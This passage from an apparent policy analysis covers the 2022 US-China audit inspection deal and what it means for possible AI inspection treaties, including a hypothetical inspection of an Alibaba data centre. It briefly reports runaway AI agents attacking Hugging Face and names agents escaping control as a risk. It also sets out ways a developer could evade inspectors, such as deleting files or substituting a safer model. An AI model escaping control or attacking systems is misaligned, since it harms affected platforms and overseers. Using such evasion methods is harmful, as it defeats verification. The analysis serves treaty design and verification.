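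After the talks broke down in November, John Neuffer of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American lobby group, wrote in a blog post that China's negotiators had said they had "zero mandate" to change their list (quoted in The Register, 2013). Neuffer was angry and represented companies that wanted the tariffs gone. But if his account is right, officials in Beijing had fixed the terms before the delegation met the Americans, and a Chinese company that wanted a different list would have had to persuade its own government before then.

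The deadlock ended after Xi and President Obama reached a bilateral deal in November 2014. China agreed to drop several important products from its exclusion list, apparently including the advanced semiconductors and medical imaging equipment, according to *U.S.-China ITA Breakthrough May Reduce Tariffs on High-Tech*, a note the law firm Perkins Coie wrote that week. Negotiators produced the final product list in July 2015. Chinese producers lost whatever they had gained from the exclusions once the top leadership wanted an agreement.

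### Why American inspectors could not see Chinese audits

A company that sells shares in the United States must have an accounting firm audit its accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check these firms' work. Its inspectors interview auditors and read their working papers, which record the evidence they examined and why they accepted the company's figures. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, and Fortune (2022) reported in July 2022 that only mainland China and Hong Kong had failed to comply.

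Chinese officials objected that audit papers might contain state secrets. The concern was plausible, since the auditor of a state oil company might well have copies of government contracts or details of energy reserves. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted American access to these papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The rules also required Chinese regulators to carry out or lead any inspection in China. An accounting firm in China could therefore break Chinese law by giving the PCAOB papers that American law required it to produce.

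The two sides tried several compromises. In 2013 they signed a memorandum on cooperation in investigations, and in 2016 they agreed on a trial inspection of one mainland accounting firm. The trial ended in deadlock because the PCAOB thought China was not letting it see enough. But according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the CSRC disclosed in April 2020 that it had given the PCAOB audit papers on 14 companies. It had also been proposing joint inspections since 2019. Its chairman, Yi Huiman, said China had never forbidden companies to provide papers to foreign regulators, according to Caixin Global's *China Urges Frank Dialogue on Cross-Border Audit Reviews* (2020).

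Yi's statement and the American complaint can both be true. China was willing to provide papers case by case through its own regulator, but the PCAOB wanted to choose which audits to inspect and see everything in them. A joint inspection would have given Chinese officials a say in which audits were inspected and what the inspectors saw.

### The threat of delisting

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a government was preventing it from fully inspecting accounting firms, the act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, to ban trading in the companies those firms audited. The PCAOB made its first such finding about China in 2021, so the ban could begin in 2024. The Senate had also passed a bill to bring the ban forward by a year.

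The law threatened companies that could do little on their own to comply. A private company could hire a good auditor and still lose its listing because the Chinese government refused to let American inspectors examine that auditor. Estimates of how many Chinese companies were at risk ranged from about 200 to more than 280, and their shares were worth about $1.3 trillion. By late September 2022, the SEC had formally identified 163 of them as using auditors that the PCAOB could not inspect.

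On 2 April 2022, seventeen days after Liu He's emergency meeting on the falling stock market, the CSRC published a draft revision of its secrecy rules for companies listed abroad. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2022) lists those rules among the obstacles to American inspections. The draft removed the requirement that Chinese regulators carry out or lead inspections in China, so it no longer ruled out the inspections the PCAOB wanted. Companies and auditors still had to protect state secrets and get approval before sending sensitive papers abroad. In April the CSRC also began helping with American requests for documents in three investigations that the PCAOB had opened in March.

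### Five state-owned companies leave New York

In May 2022 YJ Fischer, the SEC's head of international affairs, had suggested a way for China to give access without exposing its most sensitive companies. In a speech the SEC published as *Resolving the Lack of Audit Transparency in China and Hong Kong*, she said that companies "too sensitive to comply" could leave American exchanges voluntarily. The others could then accept inspections and keep their listings, according to Cooley PubCo's (2022) summary of the speech.

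On 12 August five state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai, the insurer China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. All five kept their listings in Hong Kong and mainland China. The SEC had identified them in May as companies whose auditors it could not check, according to *Five Chinese state-owned companies, under scrutiny in US, will delist from NYSE*.

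The companies gave commercial reasons for delisting. Several said that few of their shares traded in New York, and PetroChina complained of a "considerable administrative burden", according to the Deccan Herald's *Several Chinese state-owned companies to delist from NYSE*. None directly mentioned the audit dispute. But the Global Times' *Five Chinese firms announce plans to delist from US on same day* (2022) reported that their announcements appeared minutes apart, and that the CSRC soon called the delistings commercial decisions. China and the United States signed an audit agreement two weeks later.

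Five companies are unlikely to have reached the same commercial conclusion within minutes of each other. The state controlled all of them, so it could end their New York listings without negotiating with private owners. Nobody has published an order to leave, and trading volumes were indeed low. The simplest interpretation is that the listings had become more trouble than they were worth for both the companies and the state, and that officials chose the timing.

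### What the two governments agreed

The CSRC, China's finance ministry and the PCAOB signed the agreement on 26 August 2022. They did not publish the text, reportedly because China asked them not to. Each side instead described it in public statements, and the Congressional Research Service compared the two versions:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which audits to inspect | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides communicate thoroughly to plan inspections |
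| Seeing the papers | Inspectors see everything without redactions, but can only view some sensitive information on site | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviewing auditors | The PCAOB has direct access to all staff involved | Chinese regulators take part |
| Taking information away | The PCAOB keeps whatever it needs | Chinese secrecy and data laws apply, and the two sides agree on how to handle sensitive data |

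China also emphasised reciprocity. Either side could inspect relevant accounting firms in the other's territory, as Han Kun (2022) explained to its clients. This was of little practical use to the CSRC, because few American companies list in China, but it let the government present the agreement as one between equals. The CSRC also stressed that the Americans would inspect accounting firms, not the companies they audited.

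Because of the differences, the American researchers worried that China might still influence which audits the PCAOB chose, delay documents or withhold papers as state secrets. China also required the inspectors to work in Hong Kong, away from the mainland firms that did most of the audits. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement called it "only a first step" and said the real test would be whether China followed it.

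### Eight audits in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two accounting firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They began with five audits, then added two more, one from each firm, in which the firm had assisted another auditor. They added an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day.

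A second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), published on 15 December, reports that the PCAOB chose the firms and audits without consulting Chinese officials. Inspectors read thousands of unredacted pages. On two agreed dates, Chinese authorities sent them the copies they had requested. The CSRC arranged for witnesses to testify in the investigations, and the PCAOB finished taking their testimony on schedule on 11 November. The PCAOB decided that China was no longer blocking its work and withdrew the 2021 findings, which stopped the countdown to delisting.

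Both governments' descriptions of the agreement were partly right. The Americans chose what to inspect and saw the papers, but Chinese authorities passed on the documents and arranged the interviews. This gave China a visible role and a record of what the inspectors took away, but did not stop them from doing their work.

It is less clear how far the inspections reached into the state sector. The PCAOB reported that it deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. In September the Congressional Research Service had written that the first group included no company managed directly by the central government. Both statements could be true, because provinces and cities also own large companies. The PCAOB did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check.

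The inspectors found many possible faults in the audits, though no more than the PCAOB usually finds in its first inspection of a firm. The PCAOB published its final reports in May 2023, and in March 2024 it penalised three partners of KPMG's Chinese firm, according to headlines listed in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China did not end the arrangement in response to the reports or penalties.

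### The arrangement since 2022

The agreement was still working in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, visited China for four days. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai, a change from 2022, when the Americans had to work in Hong Kong. On 14 October he met the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, and a vice finance minister in Beijing. Caixin called the trip the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the cooperation began.

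The companies' listings are still insecure. Congress has since shortened the countdown in the 2020 law from three years to two, and some American politicians want to delist Chinese companies for reasons that inspections cannot settle. The Utah State Treasurer's *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials* (2025) asked the SEC in May 2025 to consider delisting them. In July 2026, two members of Congress asked the SEC to restrict companies that the Defense Department had listed as linked to China's military, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). The China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the October visit as part of an effort to keep the agreement going as Washington grows more critical of it.

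China's willingness to admit American inspectors also varies with the site. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP announced in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) that the US Food and Drug Administration had been unable to inspect the site. The committee is strongly critical of China, but it would not be surprising if China refused access to a military hospital while allowing Americans to read the papers of accountants in Shanghai.

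### Whose interests shaped the audit deal

Private companies wanted to keep selling shares in the United States. In December 2021 the CSRC said that some Chinese companies were "actively communicating" with regulators at home and abroad to arrange American listings, according to CnEVPost's *Chinese securities regulator says it recently had constructive communication with US SEC* (2021). The CSRC made the statement partly to calm investors, because it was denying reports that it wanted companies to leave New York. The statement shows that companies told officials they wanted American listings, but not that any asked for a change to the audit rules. Alibaba and other private companies with much to lose may have asked privately, but no such request is public.

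Chinese companies' wish to list abroad cannot explain why China changed its position in 2022. Companies had wanted American listings throughout the previous decade, and the state had still refused inspectors the access they demanded. The new factor was an American law with a deadline. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law "likely prompted" China to make a deal, and the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, credited Congress when she announced the result (PCAOB 2022). The CSRC attributed the same result to mutual respect and pragmatism. American officials also had a reason to praise their own law, but the order of events supports their account better than the CSRC's.

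The threat worked because China's leaders still valued foreign capital and were already worried about falling share prices. In August 2022, officials told Chinese media that the agreement would keep American listings open and calm the market (Zou 2022, *China and US Settle Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement*). This is a clear case of structural weight, which Washington used by putting the companies' American listings at risk.

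The Chinese state negotiated mainly to protect its own interests. It required inspectors to get documents through its regulator, secured special handling for sensitive data and had the first inspections take place in Hong Kong. Five of its largest state-owned companies left the New York Stock Exchange before American inspectors could examine their auditors under the new agreement. Didi, a private company whose data worried officials, had already left in June. None of the published terms can be traced to a private company, although the limits on sensitive information may also have protected business secrets. Private companies kept their access to American investors, but their auditors had to accept more intrusive inspections than China had previously allowed.

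### How far audit papers resemble AI systems

Some of what an AI inspector would want to see resembles audit papers, such as developers' records of how they trained a model, which tests they ran and what went wrong. An inspector could read these on a screen at the company's office, question the engineers who wrote them and take away only an agreed set of copies, as the PCAOB did. Inspectors could also examine an outside testing body's work instead of the developer's own systems, which would follow China's distinction between an accounting firm and the company it audits.

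Training data is harder to inspect in this way. It may contain personal information and other material covered by the data laws that the CSRC cited in 2022, and there is far too much of it to read. Inspectors could examine samples, as the PCAOB did. An auditor's papers for a single company are complete enough to show whether the auditor did its job, but a sample of a few thousand training documents could easily miss a small collection of dangerous biological data.

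A model's weights and code are more valuable to a thief than any audit paper. Audit papers describe a business, and much of what they reveal loses value as the accounts get older, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model if they have enough chips. A company that keeps its weights private, such as Baidu, would therefore have a strong reason to oppose letting inspectors take copies. DeepSeek and other developers that publish their weights have less to lose from copying, but they may care just as much about hiding their training methods. Viewing a file without copying it is also less useful for weights than for audit papers, because an inspector learns almost nothing from looking at trillions of numbers and would need to run tests on the model.

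Data centres are more like chemical plants, because they are large fixed sites that a government can declare and that inspectors would have to visit to count the chips and check what they are used for. The compromise of working in Hong Kong would therefore not help with a data centre in Guizhou. A large cloud company's data centres may also run software for banks, ministries and the police, so an inspection of one AI model could expose other customers. MIIT's experience with chemical plants would help officials prepare for such visits, but much of the sensitive material in a data centre is stored on its machines, where it is harder to cover up than factory equipment.

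The way China protected its state-owned companies in 2022 would be difficult to repeat under an AI treaty. PetroChina could delist from New York and continue its business, and the PCAOB then had no further reason to inspect its auditor. If China withdrew its most sensitive data centres from an AI treaty, the other members could no longer be confident that it was keeping to the limits.

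## 2026: the US-China AI talks and who would set inspection terms

No government has publicly asked China to admit foreign inspectors to an AI data centre. But China and the United States resumed official talks on AI risks in 2026 after a two-year break, and talks like these might one day lead to an inspection treaty.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

After President Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, notes that the last such dialogue, in May 2024, led to an agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that covers criminals and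 terrorists. He expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the session, according to MOFCOM's spokesman, He Yadong. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", the usual diplomatic wording.

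Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, the Hong Kong site Now Finance reported. Bessent hoped for a common understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state actors in cyberspace. Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for a recent case in which runaway agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI.

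Xi then made a state visit to Washington. American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the two presidents met, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed that the two countries would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold the next round of the dialogue in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

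Before the November meeting, Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would cover the sharing of testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

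Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement between the presidents, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). AsiaOne's account of his remarks includes no way for either country to check that the other complies.

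It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Neither of those accounts mentions a separate session, and a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described the round as set for that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or treated the presidents' conversation as a substitute. Neither government has announced who attended such a session or what they discussed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

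### Inspection has not come up in public

None of the public accounts of these talks mentions inspection, and the closest subject is testing methods. If American officials explained how they check whether a model can help hackers, Chinese officials could run the same test on Chinese models, but nobody would have to visit a laboratory or prove that the test was run. The incident channel also relies on trust, because each government decides what to report.

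Both plans would still depend on companies. A developer will usually be the first to notice that one of its agents has broken into someone else's computers, so the government can only pass on an alert if the company tells it. A low threshold for alerts could oblige companies to report embarrassing faults that a foreign government would then hear about, so Alibaba or OpenAI might prefer a high one. Officials on both sides might prefer a high threshold too.

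In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could enforce such duties at home, but if one suspected that the other was not enforcing them, it might eventually ask for a way to check.

Chinese scholars writing about the talks have mostly wanted modest steps. Aisafetychina summarises several proposals from May, none of which includes inspection. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on evaluating models, exercises based on imagined incidents and ways to communicate about real ones. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted more detailed controls on AI in nuclear forces, based on limits both sides could accept.

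Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set conditions that would matter in any negotiation over inspections. She wanted exchanges to be reciprocal and limited to high-risk subjects, with developing countries included in the wider rules. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into technology review or compliance frameworks that the United States alone defined. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to put civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services under security controls. There is no sign that Cai was repeating a company's request, although Alibaba could have made the same argument.

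Washington may be as large an obstacle to inspection as Beijing. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump publicly rejected limits on AI while his officials were discussing them with China in September. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Sheehan thinks the most important measures will, at least for now, be those that each country takes at home, and he expects the two to coordinate lightly. An inspection treaty would require each country to accept restrictions because the other has promised to do the same, which he thinks neither is likely to do.

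### Who would negotiate for China

China has already changed who leads its side of the talks once. In 2024 the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the delegation. Sheehan lists the other participants as the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a party body. The Americans sent officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and, he believes, only one other agency, the Commerce Department. In September 2026 the talks took place within a trade negotiation, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side. MOFCOM, which was not on the 2024 list, announced the talks and named only the two leaders.

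Personal ties probably explain much of this. Bessent and He already dealt with each other on trade, and Sheehan had called He the "most logical counterpart" before the first session. Vice finance minister Liao Min reportedly helped arrange the dialogue with Bessent before the May summit, although his ministry has little to do with AI policy.

The trade channel may give companies a better chance of being heard. MOFCOM had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and July, so its officials knew what worried those companies. But nobody has reported that a company briefed the Chinese team before the New York talks, and companies had little to ask for on the subjects discussed there, such as runaway agents.

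Inspection would require more legal and technical work than an incident hotline, and the Foreign Ministry's arms control department would probably do much of the drafting. The department already coordinates AI policy within the ministry, and its head also holds the title "coordinator for AI affairs". Sheehan expects it to run the delegation if the Foreign Ministry takes the lead again. His other candidate to lead is the NDRC, because of its coordinating role. The NDRC has also managed national computing infrastructure projects, so it should know a good deal about where the large data centres are and who uses them.

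Other agencies would handle the parts of a treaty that overlap with their existing work:

- The CAC would advise on model tests and training data. Its standards committee has a new working group on AI safety, but the agency has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials.
- MOFCOM would decide whether showing something to an inspector counted as exporting it.
- MIIT would probably prepare the sites, as it does for chemical inspections.
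- The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, tests systems for flaws that hackers could exploit. It would want to know what inspectors might learn about Chinese networks.
- The police ministry and the armed forces would try to protect any site that handled their own data.

The 2024 delegation did not include the security and military bodies, but they would not need to attend the talks to block a clause. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so military objections can reach him without passing through the Foreign Ministry.

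Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leaders, would decide whether China accepted inspection. They would probably leave technical details, such as how an inspector reads a computer log, to the ministries. Companies would have little chance of changing the leaders' decision but a better chance of influencing those details.

Even there, a company might persuade officials who lack the power to change policy. Sheehan observes that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often have little experience of foreigners or interest in dealing with them. A diplomat could agree with Alibaba about how much notice inspectors should give but lack the authority to change China's position, much as the trade delegation reportedly could not change its list in 2013.

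### Why officials might need the companies

To protect a secret, officials need to know which details would reveal it. The arrangement of chips in a building and the cables between them can help a rival work out how a company trains large models, even if the number of chips seems harmless. Electricity use over several weeks can show when a training run started and roughly how large it was. Alibaba's engineers would know which of these details competitors already understood and which were still valuable.

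If a company claimed that a particular log was too sensitive to show, officials could get a second opinion from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both have a significant role in testing AI. Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the government launched in 2025 as its first counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Sheehan has heard that the association is under the NDRC, though it is not formally part of the government. However, these bodies do not run Alibaba's data centres, so they would have to ask the company how its systems worked.

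Some of this advice may already have influenced officials. To prepare their export proposals, MOFCOM officials had to decide which parts of an AI system foreigners should not receive. Inspection negotiators would face almost the same question and would probably start with MOFCOM's list. If companies helped MOFCOM distinguish between using a model online and receiving its weights, their advice could shape a treaty without further lobbying.

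Companies with business abroad would also give the state a reason to negotiate. Foreign governments might refuse to let banks or hospitals use Chinese models unless someone had checked how the developer trained and secured them. Alibaba and Z.ai would then have much to gain from inspections that foreigners trusted, which would give them structural weight, as in the audit dispute. A company that sold only within China would have much less to lose if talks failed.

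The companies could also make a treaty less effective. Alibaba could take two days to find records, or provide them in a form that only its own software could read. It could also split a large training run among several data centres too small to require declaration, which might be legal. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew their custom agents when the rules on AI companions took effect, so large companies do sometimes change their products to avoid a regulatory burden. To close such gaps, negotiators would have to ask engineers to identify them.

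Delaying inspections would be risky for a company. If inspectors complained, the Chinese government would be accused of cheating, and it could punish the company responsible. Foreign governments would also find it hard to tell whether Alibaba was acting slowly by its own choice or on officials' orders. The threat of obstruction probably gives companies little bargaining power over the terms, though negotiators would have reason to avoid terms that no company could carry out.

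### Why the companies might have little say

The state would put its own secrets first, as it did in the audit agreement. A promise to protect Alibaba's trade secrets would not settle officials' concerns about government records stored in the same data centre. If the security agencies objected to a visit, Alibaba's willingness to receive inspectors would make no difference.

Sovereignty would be a separate problem. Cai objects to frameworks that the United States defines alone, and that objection would apply even if inspectors saw nothing valuable. Chinese negotiators might therefore resist American inspectors but accept a team from an international body in which China had a vote. Alibaba might care much more about the inspectors' technical skill than about who employed them, since a careless inspector could interrupt a training run that cost millions of dollars.

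The companies must already give the state wide access to their systems. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires AI providers to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors. Chinese officials could collect what a treaty required and hand it over, as they did with audit papers, so they would not have to offer the companies better terms to get their consent.

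Those duties are to Chinese officials, however, and Chinese law limits what a company may show foreigners. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021, an organisation needs official approval to give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. International inspectors might not count as either, and a treaty would presumably set its own procedure. But a company that wanted to be more open than the government could hardly invite inspectors on its own.

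Under the duty to cooperate, a ministry can order Alibaba to hand over a year of computing records, but it may still need Alibaba's engineers to interpret them. The duty is therefore a strong argument that companies have no veto, but a weaker argument that they have no influence through their expertise.

### A visit to an Alibaba data centre

Suppose a treaty requires its members to declare large data centres and report their biggest training runs. International inspectors make a routine visit to a site in China where Alibaba trains its Qwen models and also serves cloud customers. They want to check that the number of chips matches China's declaration and that no large training run has gone unreported.

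Neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government has published a position on such a visit. The preferences and deciding bodies in this table are inferred from the companies' businesses, the agencies' current duties and what China has accepted elsewhere.

| Term | Alibaba's likely preference | The state's likely preference | Who would probably decide | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | A size threshold that also covers its rivals | No sites that serve the military, police or other sensitive users | The party leadership, with advice from the NDRC and the security and military bodies | Declared chemical plants; the departure of five state-owned companies from New York |
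| Notice | Several days, to pause work safely and warn customers | Several days, to prepare the site and send officials | The Foreign Ministry and MIIT | The CWC's minimum of 48 or 120 hours for many civilian plants |
| Chip counts | A total, without the layout of the site | A total that reveals little about Chinese chips or where others came from | The NDRC and MIIT | Checks of chemical plants against their declarations |
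| Logs | Summaries that hide customers and training methods | Summaries that hide government users and sensitive data | The CAC and the security agencies | Audit papers, some of which inspectors could only view on site |
| Code | Explanations or short extracts, with no copies | The same | MOFCOM and the CAC | Explanations of algorithms under Article 19 |
| Model weights | Tests on Alibaba's machines, with no copies of unpublished weights | The same | MOFCOM and the science ministry | The proposed export exemption for online use |
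| Escorts | Its own engineers throughout, with few officials | Officials in charge, with engineers to answer questions | MIIT and the security agencies | Chinese regulators' role in interviews with auditors |
| Protection of secrets | Compensation for leaks, and limits on what rivals and Chinese regulators learn | Priority for state secrets and control over what leaves China | The party leadership and the security agencies | Confidentiality rules for CAC inspections; data handling in the audit deal |

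The company and officials could favour the same notice period for different reasons. A large training run can last for weeks. Engineers save the model at intervals so they can stop and restart it, but a pause leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, so the company would want time to choose a convenient moment. Officials would want time to rehearse the visit, as they did at the petrochemical plant in Urumqi. The CWC gives a plant at least 48 hours' notice if it handles chemicals in the treaty's second category and 120 hours, or five days, if it handles less dangerous ones. A five-day period for data centres would therefore suit both Alibaba and MIIT, and could be copied from the older treaty.

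Five days might be too long for the other members. Alibaba could not easily remove tens of thousands of chips in that time, but it could stop an undeclared run and delete files. The treaty would then need records that the company could not alter. Engineers might suggest a system that seals each day's log, so that inspectors could detect later changes without seeing the contents. If officials adopted such a system because Alibaba had explained that it was possible, the company would have influenced the treaty through expertise, even if the system made it harder for Alibaba to cheat.

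Chip counts are politically sensitive because of American export controls. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s and was probably many years behind with its own chips. A count that separated Huawei's chips from Nvidia's would help Washington test that judgement. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls were still major disputes when the presidents met. Alibaba might fear that a detailed count would lead to tighter controls on what it could buy, and the state would share that fear.

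The exemption for online use in MOFCOM's export proposals offers a compromise on weights. Inspectors could send questions to a model on Alibaba's machines and record the replies. They would also need to check that Alibaba had connected them to the right model and not a safer one. That would probably require some access to the weights, which both Alibaba and MOFCOM would want to limit.

A treaty that gave China long notice of inspections, summary logs and a ban on copying weights would not be evidence of Alibaba's influence, because the state would have wanted those terms anyway. The terms could also result from lobbying by American companies. China would almost certainly insist on equal treatment, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to receive inspectors too. If they persuaded Washington to demand strict protection for weights, Alibaba would benefit without lobbying. Chinese chemical plants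 already benefit in this way from inspection protocols that American chemical companies say they helped to develop.

Alibaba and the government would also disagree about which data centres should be inspected. The government might offer Alibaba's data centre partly to keep inspectors away from those owned by state telecommunications companies. Alibaba would want those companies to face the same visits, because otherwise only private developers would bear the cost of inspections and the risk of leaks. A rule covering every site above a certain size would suit Alibaba better than a list drawn up by officials. The other members would probably want such a rule too, so its presence in the treaty would not prove that Alibaba had persuaded the government.

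Alibaba and the government might also disagree about publishing the results. A favourable inspection report could help Alibaba sell cloud services in Europe or South-East Asia, but officials might prefer to keep even a good report confidential to avoid having to publish a bad one later. Compensation could also be disputed, because Alibaba would want to know who would pay if an inspector leaked a training method, while the government might not want to promise money for a loss that would be hard to measure.

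The most revealing dispute would be over how Chinese regulators could use the findings. An inspection might show that Alibaba had trained on data it had no right to use, or had favoured its own services over those of its cloud customers. Alibaba would want the treaty, or the Chinese law implementing it, to bar the CAC and the market regulator from fining it based on the findings. The state would gain little from this limit and would lose useful information about a company it has punished before. If Alibaba had asked for the limit before negotiators agreed on it, and no foreign government had, the clause would be much better evidence of company influence than any protection for weights or code.
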